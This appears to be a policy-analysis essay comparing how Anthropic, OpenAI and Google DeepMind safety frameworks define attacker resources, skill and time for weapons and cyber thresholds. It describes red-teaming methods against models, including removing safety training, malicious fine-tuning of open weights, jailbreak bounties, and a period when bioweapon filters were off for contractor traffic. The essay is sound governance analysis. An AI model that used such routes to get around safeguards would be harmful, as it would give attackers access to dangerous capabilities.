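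Anthropic restricts cyber misuse by other means. Claude has found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* explains that the company's rules on breaking cryptography are part of its Usage Policy and product safeguards. These rules determine what customers may do, but they don't commit the company to stronger protections once a model reaches a stated level of ability.

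If Anthropic wrote a cyber threshold modelled on its lower weapons threshold, it would describe the attacker by technical background, which might be the wrong criterion. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors was "no longer technical skill but orchestration". The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most skilled.

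### What version 2.2 specified

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the weaker weapons attacker in more detail than its successor does. An appendix compares what people could achieve given full access to the model without safeguards to what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. These people start without specialised expertise, but they have up to a year and money, though the appendix doesn't say how much. Even so, a tester would know how long the attacker might work and what to compare the results with. Anthropic admitted that the comparison was hard to make in practice. Version 3.4 leaves these details out of the lower threshold.

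Before a model could be judged safely below a threshold, the older version also required that researchers with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" try and fail to get sufficiently useful results from it. They had to assume that an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so they had to test it without its safety training. They also had to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and at a minimum had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. The policy left a margin for later improvements available to a "moderately resourced group", meaning one without large custom infrastructure or confidential information.

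This rule replaced one in the 2023 policy, which called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. If that meant 1% of training compute, testers of a model that cost $100 million to train would have spent $1 million, the budget ceiling for RAND's OC3. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of adversaries, because specific methods could become outdated. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, but it thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

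In version 3.4, the number and the rule appear only in the history of changes at the end. Anthropic still promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evaluations. The policy no longer ties testers' resources to an attacker's, though the testers may be working as hard as before.

Version 2.2 was most specific about thieves. The ASL-3 security standard covers:

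- hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams
- employees without access to the systems that process model weights
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

It does not cover:

- state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with novel attacks or through a compromised insider
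- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop novel attacks using previously unknown software flaws
- employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, and employees whom a state has compromised

A list like this is useful mainly because outsiders can dispute it. RAND's OC3, for instance, includes insiders with significant access, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on insiders even though the two share a number. The policy also estimates that the standard requires 5 to 10% of employees to work on security, but it gives no figure for the attacker's effort.

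Anthropic excludes the strongest outside thieves because it expects testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning covers how a state would use the model, but not what happens if the state sells or publishes the weights. Anthropic's partial answer is that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. It has also argued that a thief would have to offer the model widely without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Shutting it down may work against a public website, but it would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

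### Two days of testing for a project of months

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) supplies some of what the policy omits. It assumes that building a biological weapon takes months, and that non-experts would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or longer. Anthropic therefore concentrates on jailbreaks that work for nearly any question in the field and leave the model's abilities intact. It worries less about jailbreaks that work briefly or make the answers worse.

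It is cautious to assume a long project when testing what a model can do, because more time usually lets an attacker achieve more. The same assumption is less cautious when designing safeguards, because an attacker who needs months of help gives the company more chances to notice than one who gets a detailed plan in a single session. Anthropic acknowledges that a single session might be enough and says it is "not in a position to have a confident view". Its filters also aim to block short requests, but it is less confident in them if short conversations turn out to be enough.

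The tests were much shorter than the project. In the main trial for the lower threshold, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet but none of Anthropic's models, and other groups had both the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
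|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |
| Anthropic's line for ASL-3 | about 70% | 2.8 times |

The range for Opus 4 runs from 50% to 76%, so it is unclear from the trial whether the model was above or below the line. Every participant who used Opus 4 made critical errors. Anthropic gave the model ASL-3 protections anyway, because it could no longer rule out the need for them. Sonnet 4 scored clearly below the line and kept the weaker ASL-2 protections.

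That decision about Sonnet 4 relied partly on a two-day trial, although the policy then in force assumed an attacker with up to a year, about 180 times as long. More time would have helped the internet-only group too, so the trial can't show whether the gap between the groups would have widened or narrowed. The trial also used the internet as it was at the time as its baseline, whereas the policy specified the resources available in 2023.

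Other tests had similar limits. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days, and two sets of automated virology tasks either scored the best of five attempts or counted any success in five. An attacker who asks dozens of questions over several weeks can make more than five attempts, though checking which answer was right is slow and expensive in biology. Anthropic did not repeat the two-day trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time. It saves such costly trials for weaker models, where the result could change which protections apply. That is a sensible use of a limited testing budget, but it leaves less evidence about human users for the most capable models than for weaker ones.

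For the higher threshold, PhD-level experts used Opus 4.6 to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more would rule out the danger. Experts who spent two days exploring weapon designs with the model found it useful for speed and breadth, but not consistently capable of original ideas. Nobody gives a team millions of dollars to try to build a real weapon as a test, so any conclusion about a well-resourced team is an extrapolation from small tests. Anthropic considers this risk low "but with substantial uncertainty", and lists attackers' skill among its uncertainties about known weapons.

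According to the report, Anthropic also offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100hackers a month have taken part in the programme. Anthropic acknowledges that the programme could lose its value if jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere. Science graduates with ordinary savings are unlikely to outbid it, but a team with $2 million could pay that sum more than 40 times. The reward is therefore a much better defence against the attackers in the lower threshold than against those in the higher one.

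Anthropic has since tried to prepare for better-funded attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, partly to stay ahead of state-sponsored groups with large teams. The company compared an automated system with the bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. Hundreds of freelance hackers are a demanding comparison, and one that outsiders can understand, but they are not equivalent to a state team that works full-time and keeps what it finds.

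Anthropic also cited such attackers when it explained why it had launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It was concerned about sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and about state weapons programmes that the model's abilities could accelerate. Anthropic therefore assumed a far stronger attacker for that model's safeguards than it does for the lower weapons threshold.

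### Flexible arguments still need a stated attacker

Anthropic has a reasonable case against specifying everything in advance, since a developer in 2023 could not have known which filters would work in 2026. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls that each safety level required, but the company came to consider these lists "overly rigid". Version 3.4 instead asks for a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Williams and Freund also relay Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause.

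This is a reason to keep methods flexible, but it doesn't justify leaving the attacker unspecified. Anthropic itself says it prefers to focus on the argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address". A developer can't argue that its safeguards are strong enough without specifying what they must withstand. If the policy specified an attacker with five biologists, $2 million and a year, Anthropic could still change every filter and test.

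The missing budget matters less for the strongest models because Anthropic has applied ASL-3 protections to every model with general abilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's, without waiting for proof that they were necessary. Webull reported that by August 2026 the company was acting as though its models had crossed the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one. The budget still matters for deciding whether those protections are sufficient, whether a cheaper model can do without them, and when a model reaches the higher threshold.

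The need for secrecy could justify leaving out some details. Version 2.2 mentions a confidential list of weapons-related abilities that would trigger stronger protections, which Anthropic planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Publishing that list could help an attacker. Publishing a rough budget would help much less. If even a rough budget were too sensitive, the figures could be kept secret, as they are in the nuclear industry, though there a regulator sets them and checks the operator's defences.

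Anthropic mostly checks itself. Williams and Freund, who came to view version 3.0 fairly favourably, still describe the company as "grading its own homework". The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, asks for one. Outside reviewers can catch mistakes when they have something definite to check, but they can't check a budget that nobody has written down. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary of a staff survey.

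Even a precise description of the attacker would not have revealed the weakness that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The February report had counted up to 10,000 exemptions from the weapons filters at one life sciences company, a few hundred elsewhere, and a separate service for people with US security clearances. But from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", evidently Anthropic's label for the weaker kind of weapons attacker. Such a person could have used Claude without the filters by getting a job rating its answers, with no need for a jailbreak, stolen weights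 or any money.

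## OpenAI's frameworks and its test against a well-funded attacker

OpenAI's capability thresholds specify no budget, length of time or team size. Its researchers did state a budget in August 2025, when they tried to make one of its models as dangerous as an attacker with millions of dollars could. A year later, OpenAI decided that another model, Astra, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability.

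OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) is the company's own policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI. When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The older document covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the newer one covers more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An attacker needs far fewer resources to kill 51 people than to kill thousands, but the capability thresholds in the two documents are almost the same.

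### Who the thresholds describe

The Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development of a Critical model. The 2026 document has three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that add little to public information, and Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the wording of High and Critical.

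| Threshold | Attacker in the 2025 document | Attacker in the 2026 document |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High or Tier 2 | A "novice" making a known threat | The same |
| Biology, Critical or Tier 3 | An "expert" making a new threat, or no human at all | The same |
| Cyber, High or Tier 2 | None named | "Small organizations" |
| Cyber, Critical or Tier 3 | None named | None named |

Both documents define a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". That wording is close to Anthropic's for its lower weapons threshold and leaves the same gaps. Neither defines "expert". A virologist working alone and the head of a state laboratory with a hundred staff are both experts, but they would need very different help from a model.

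OpenAI defines the baseline more exactly. It compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. An earlier baseline makes a model's contribution look larger, so OpenAI's choice is more cautious. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

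The Preparedness Framework also shows that OpenAI has considered attackers' budgets. The company tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the tools of 2021 could not produce the same outcome at that scale, "by that threat actor, or for that cost". Applying this test requires some idea of the actor and the cost, but the published thresholds include no cost, and the 2025 cyber thresholds include no actor either.

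A model reaches the High cyber threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The 2026 version adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This identifies who benefits, but "small" could cover a wide range of budgets. Blaze and colleagues assumed a small business would have $10,000, while RAND assumes a ten-person crime syndicate would have up to $1 million. The addition may also narrow the threshold, because a model that only large criminal groups could afford to run at scale could meet the 2025 definition without helping any small organisation.

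A model reaches the top cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The attacker's skill hardly matters because nobody has to guide the model, but money and time still do. A model that finds such flaws for $500 of computing and one that needs $5 million would both meet this threshold, though far more people could afford to misuse the first.

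Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, thought the 2025 document was better structured than its predecessor, but wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that he was "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber".

OpenAI also does not specify what level of thief its security should stop, such as a criminal gang or a state. Both documents describe the kinds of controls OpenAI uses and refer to general standards such as ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security.

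### How hard OpenAI's testers should try

The Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the AI model. To match "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", testers use the model's most capable settings, the best scaffolding available and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning.

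This is a sensible rule, similar to the one Anthropic has since dropped, but it depends on a threat model that is not fully public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes biological threat models covering lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. For the High threshold, OpenAI has developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It shares them with selected outside experts but not with the public, because they might help an attacker. As with Anthropic's confidential list, that is a weaker reason to withhold rough budgets than to withhold the details.

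The 2026 framework does not repeat the aim of matching the adversary, but OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices, so the aim presumably still applies. The 2026 framework also says, in almost the same words as the 2025 one, that OpenAI treats one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because scaffolding and other techniques keep improving.

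Test results show the least a model can do, but outsiders can't infer from them how much more an attacker with ten times the testers' budget would achieve. OpenAI allows for this with "appropriate safety margins", which it does not quantify, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had. If OpenAI stated the attacker's budget, it could quantify the margin. For instance, testers who spend $50,000 to represent an attacker with $1 million know that their budget is too small by a factor of 20.

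### An attacker with seven figures to spend

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, so the company could not withdraw it if someone made it more dangerous. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous it could become. They assumed an attacker with these resources:

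- **Skill:** technical expertise and a good knowledge of machine learning, but not enough skill or computing power to build a comparable model from scratch.
- **Tools:** strong infrastructure for training models.
- **Data:** the ability to collect specialised material on harmful capabilities.
- **Compute:** a large budget, for example "7 figures USD in GPU hours", which means between $1 million and just under $10 million.

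The limit on the attacker's skill makes sense because someone who could build an equally good model would gain little from the release. The computing budget falls between RAND's ceilings for OC3 and OC4 and excludes salaries, data and laboratories. The description gives no deadline or team size.

This attacker is far stronger than the novice in the biology threshold. But both could contribute to the same danger, since a well-funded group might retrain the model and publish it for novices to use. Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

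The researchers had some advantage over a real attacker because they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. But their training dataset was fairly small, left out some important skills, and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolding was also simple, and they acknowledge that more elaborate systems, in which a model delegates work to copies of itself, have done better elsewhere.

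The researchers first removed the model's safety training, after which it almost never refused unsafe requests. They then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. To estimate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a leading closed model, they compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which was available only through the company's services. They also tested three Chinese models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what attackers already had. They did not retrain these three or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the open alternatives could become.

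### What the money bought

The biology version did best on written questions and worst on practical laboratory problems.

| Biology test | Expert mark | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, and level with the three open models within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | Below the experts, about level with Kimi K2 and one point above o3 |
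| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Scores did not rise when the researchers used more compute on each question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most popular answer. This is what one would expect if the model's most probable answer is often wrong.

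In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from "advanced threat actors" using AI to expand their operations, whereas the 2026 framework emphasizes "small organizations". On professional-level hacking puzzles, any improvement from their extra training was within the margin of error, and the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

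The main puzzle scores counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked. The researchers fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. At a hypothetical price of $10 an attempt, that would cost $3,670 per puzzle, less than 0.4% of the smallest seven-figure budget. The assumed attacker could easily pay for hundreds of attempts, so the main scores understate what it could do with puzzles of this kind.

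Wallace and colleagues reply that a well-resourced attacker may be able to make hundreds of attempts when working in private, for example by searching open-source code for flaws. Against a live system, so many failures would probably discourage anyone trying to stay hidden. This is reasonable, but it means that an attacker with a given budget is more dangerous when the target can't notice the attack.

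### How the study affected the release

The study was only part of the basis for deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after the extra training. Much of the case depended on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The retrained model was generally no better than o3. The study did not compare novices who had the model with novices who had only the tools available in 2021.

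OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out during the work. OpenAI found them competitive with its own model, so it concluded that the release would not significantly advance the field.

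This is the "risk creep" that a fixed baseline is meant to prevent. Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and advised developers to consider a model's total danger as well as the danger it adds.

### What the outside reviewers wanted

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

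METR had asked OpenAI to clarify what it assumed about the compute, skill and data of "low-resource actors". OpenAI responded by describing the attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, although few people would call that low-resource. METR counted the request as met. OpenAI postponed estimating future costs.

OpenAI's threat model also left out some plausible routes to harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker who downloaded those weights would benefit from the company's spending for free, so the attacker's own budget would be a poor measure of the danger.

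Two of the urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected also concerned attackers' methods. One was to have the model produce several answers and choose the best in every test. OpenAI expected little further gain from this. The other was to measure what someone could achieve by using a closed model and switching to an open one whenever the closed model refused. OpenAI argued that this would reveal little because closed models rarely refused its test questions, which were mostly harmless. But an attacker's real questions would trigger more refusals. The combination is worth testing with more realistic questions, because an attacker could use it for little more than the price of a subscription.

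METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasons for them. Without the criteria, outsiders can't check whether its later decisions were consistent. According to METR, o3 beat the expert mark on three of four biology tests, failing only ProtocolQA, and OpenAI judged it to be below High. In September 2026 Astra also passed three of four tests and failed only ProtocolQA, but OpenAI treated it as High. The two judgements may well be consistent, because the tests were not all the same, o3 also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI called its decision on Astra precautionary.

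OpenAI relied on the study again in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content according to a written policy. It decided that the earlier worst-case findings applied to these models because they were versions of gpt-oss trained without additional biology or cybersecurity data. That argument works for close relatives of the original model but not for a more capable one.

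Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as making models resistant to harmful retraining. Closed models already score well above those in the study. In August 2025 no model OpenAI tested reached the 36.4% expert mark on TroubleshootingBench, and 13 months later Astra scored 48.4%. An open model as capable as Astra would need its own test, since its developer could no longer argue that it was weaker than o3.

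### Astra and the missing budget

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinions. It repeats the threshold's wording but does not specify an attacker, budget, working time, tools or number of attempts.

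"Cannot rule out" is hard to interpret without those details. Astra might have come close to success after a modest effort, or OpenAI might have thought Astra could succeed with far more compute than anyone had tried. The first case would worry defenders much more, because many more attackers could repeat a modest effort.

The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified protections that meet the framework's Critical standard. In August the company introduced stricter security and paused only those activities with Astra that did not yet comply. This pause was narrower than the framework's wording suggests, unless OpenAI had already specified the protections.

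OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, replaced the provisional judgement with a definite one that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access". The system card, published two days later, described the tools and access Astra had in two tests on real software. OpenAI gave it source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. Experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

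| Target | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | A working attack on a version that lacked some of its normal protections | 29 hours |
| Web browser | The same attack adapted to the official release | 12 more hours |
| Core of an operating system | An attack that gave an ordinary user greater control of the machine | Within 12 hours |

The people and time this requires are similar to what the weakest attackers on RAND's scale have. One person could start such a run with a short instruction and have a result within two days. The person would need some judgement, because OpenAI's experts noticed that the first browser lacked protections and asked Astra to try again. But an attacker would probably discover this when the attack failed on a real target.

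The cost is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't give the number of tokens or a price for these tests. Up to 64 subagents working for 41 hours is at most 2,624 subagent-hours. If each subagent-hour cost $1, the browser attack would cost about $2,600, which an OC2 attacker could afford. At $100 each, it would cost about $262,000 and require an OC3 budget. These prices are invented, but they show that the actual price could determine whether a lone criminal could afford the attack or only a well-funded gang could.

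Irregular, an outside security company, found clearer limits. It reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened" systems. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because of how long the models worked, how much computing they had or what each tester meant by "hardened". OpenAI's choice of the more cautious classification was sensible given its own results, but the threshold doesn't specify how much effort should count.

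Irregular's other results show how much extra attempts and money can matter. Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. Irregular estimated that, across all its tests, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. For tasks that both models can do, an attacker with a fixed budget could expect roughly three times as many successes with Astra.

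An attacker would also have to get past the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, the version of Astra for approved security researchers completed 92% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, while the standard version completed 2.4%. An ordinary customer would need a jailbreak or an approved researcher's account to get similar help. OpenAI says it aims to make finding a widely usable jailbreak take "considerable time and effort", but it does not estimate how much.

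OpenAI reports that part of its own search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in hours on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. That would cost $300,000 at an assumed $1.50 an hour, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. The testers could also see Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, so an outsider would probably find less for the same money. The search found new jailbreaks that helped with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

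For these safeguards, OpenAI says it considers both "well-resourced actors and smaller operations", and asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time or cost of an attack. It does not say which of these attackers it assumed when it judged Astra Critical. The omission did little harm in this case, because the judgement led to stronger protections. It could matter more for a future model that finds the same flaws but needs a hundred times as much computing power. OpenAI would have to decide whether that model is also Critical without guidance from its threshold.

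OpenAI already reports how well Astra resists jailbreaks as an "attacker budget", measured in attempts, grows, and how often the model turns known flaws into working exploits as it uses more tokens. OpenAI could set a threshold at a point on such a curve, such as a working attack on a hardened browser for less than $10,000 of computing.

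## Google's framework: "low to medium resourced actors"

In the February 2025 version of Google's framework, a model reached one of the cyber thresholds if it cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Google dropped that test in September 2025. The current version, 3.1, published in April 2026, gives no figure for any attacker's money, time or staff.

### Attackers described by resources

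Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels" and recommends a level of security for the model's weights at each one.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the help leads to | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattack | Not stated | The same | Level 2+ |
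| Manipulation (exploratory) | Not stated | The same, through large changes in people's beliefs and behaviour | Level 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | Not stated | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| Automating AI research | Not stated | Full automation of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

Google doesn't define "low" or "medium". Its glossary covers terms such as "model" and "safety case" but no type of attacker. RAND's budget limits for its three lowest grades of attacker range from $1,000 to $1 million, and a reader could reasonably take "medium" to mean $10,000 or $1 million.

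The wording has one advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which describe the weaker weapons attacker by technical background. Google's threshold covers skilled people with few resources, such as a virologist with a PhD and $5,000, whom the other two leave out because they aren't novices. It doesn't cover state programmes with large budgets, so a model that helped only them would stay below the threshold, however much it helped.

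"Expected harm" is the damage an attack would do multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible attacks. Google's definition thus includes probability, which Jackson and colleagues found missing from developers' cyber thresholds, and it also depends on the number of attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with $5,000 each would attempt an attack, and that the model raises each one's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. That adds 0.1 successful attacks on average. If ten groups with $500,000 each would also try, and the model raises each group's chance by 4 percentage points, they add another 0.4. A tester who reads "medium" narrowly and leaves out the groups would count only a fifth of the additional successful attacks.

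Google doesn't specify how much harm is "severe" or how much additional probability of it is too much. It measures the model's help in "reference scenarios", which the framework doesn't describe. For its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it acknowledged that its estimates of the resulting harm were highly uncertain. That uncertainty is a good reason not to publish a precise estimate of harm, but Google could still state the attacker's budget, because it chooses that assumption itself.

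Version 3.1 also added a lower weapons threshold, called a "tracked capability level", for attacks that would do "significant but not severe" harm. The attackers are the same as before, though Google could have specified weaker ones, since smaller attacks usually take fewer resources. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, points out that Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm.

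For all these kinds of misuse, Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, which is about as strict as OpenAI's 2021 baseline. But when Google decides whether a release is safe enough, it also considers rivals' models. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it regards the extra risk from its own model as probably low. The fixed baseline prevents "risk creep" when Google judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the comparison with rivals allows it when Google decides how to respond.

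The cyber threshold requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce additional expected harm at severe scale, so whether the uplift is sufficient depends on how much harm it leads to. Because Google doesn't specify an attacker, the threshold covers everyone from amateurs to states. This avoids excluding any dangerous group, but it leaves testers with no particular attacker to imitate.

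### What the tenfold test measured

Google has changed the attacker in its framework more than once.

| Version | Weapons attacker | Cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | A non-expert making a known biological threat, or an expert making a new one | An amateur carrying out a severe attack, or full automation of opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| 2.0, February 2025 | A low-resourced actor | A tenfold cut in the cost or resources of a high-impact attack, or full automation as before |
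| 3.0, September 2025 | Low to medium resourced actors | Sufficient uplift for additional expected harm |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same | The same |

Google DeepMind first defined threat actors by their skill, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and later by their resources. Changing "low" to "low to medium" widened the group of actors, which makes the weapons threshold easier for a model to reach.

In cybersecurity, testers could apply the tenfold test by estimating the price of an attack with and without the model and dividing one by the other. But the ratio is a poor measure of danger without a starting price. If an operation falls from $10 million to $1 million, it moves from RAND's ceiling for leading states' standard operations to its ceiling for a crime syndicate. If another falls from $1 million to $100,000, the syndicate could already afford it, and a lone professional with $10,000 still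 can't. Both prices fall tenfold, but different attackers gain access. The ratio also can't be calculated for an attack that nobody could previously carry out at any price.

Expected harm is the better measure in principle, because it includes both how many people can now attack and how much damage they would do. Google DeepMind (2025) said when it released version 3.0 that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats, but the new cyber definition is harder to test than the old one because it drops the cost figure, which outsiders could check. Google could have kept the figure and added a starting point, for example by asking whether an attack that used to cost $5 million now costs less than $100,000.

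While the tenfold test was in force, Google researchers also published a method for studying attack costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real instances of AI use in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attack chains, sequences of stages such as finding a target, breaking in and staying hidden. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most effort and where AI could make the greatest difference.

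A hypothetical example shows why the bottlenecks matter. Suppose an attack costs $100,000: $70,000 to develop a way in, $20,000 to avoid detection and $10,000 to write deceptive emails. A model that writes the emails for free cuts the total by 10%. A model that makes developing the way in 90% cheaper cuts the total to $37,000, which is a large saving but not a tenfold one. The total can fall to $10,000 only if the stages the model doesn't help with made up no more than a tenth of the original cost. The tenfold test was therefore demanding, because a model had to help with nearly every expensive part of the attack to meet it.

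Test scores are hard to convert into attack costs. A model that solves half of a set of hacking challenges doesn't halve an attacker's costs, because the attacker still has to pay experts to solve the other half, which probably cost more. According to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro using an internal dataset described by Rodriguez and colleagues and concluded that the model had not reached the cyber thresholds.

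### Who gains and who can steal

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced recommended security levels in version 2.0. For weapons, the current argument has four steps, the last of which Google leaves implicit:

1. Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a theft or leak of the weights could be highly damaging.
2. Low to medium resourced actors would probably gain the most from the model.
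3. Those actors are unlikely to be a serious theft threat at the level of OC3, RAND's grade for crime syndicates and insiders.
4. The weights therefore don't need the full protection designed to stop OC3.

The result is Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include teams that look for insider threats, background checks, checks of training data for tampering, mock attacks that imitate well-resourced hacking groups, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour.

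Google DeepMind used almost exactly the same argument in version 3.0 to justify plain SL2, then recommended a higher level in version 3.1 without revising the argument. The higher level is an improvement, but the argument no longer explains it. The added measures are meant to give some protection against roughly the attackers RAND places in OC3, who by Google's own reasoning are not the people to worry about.

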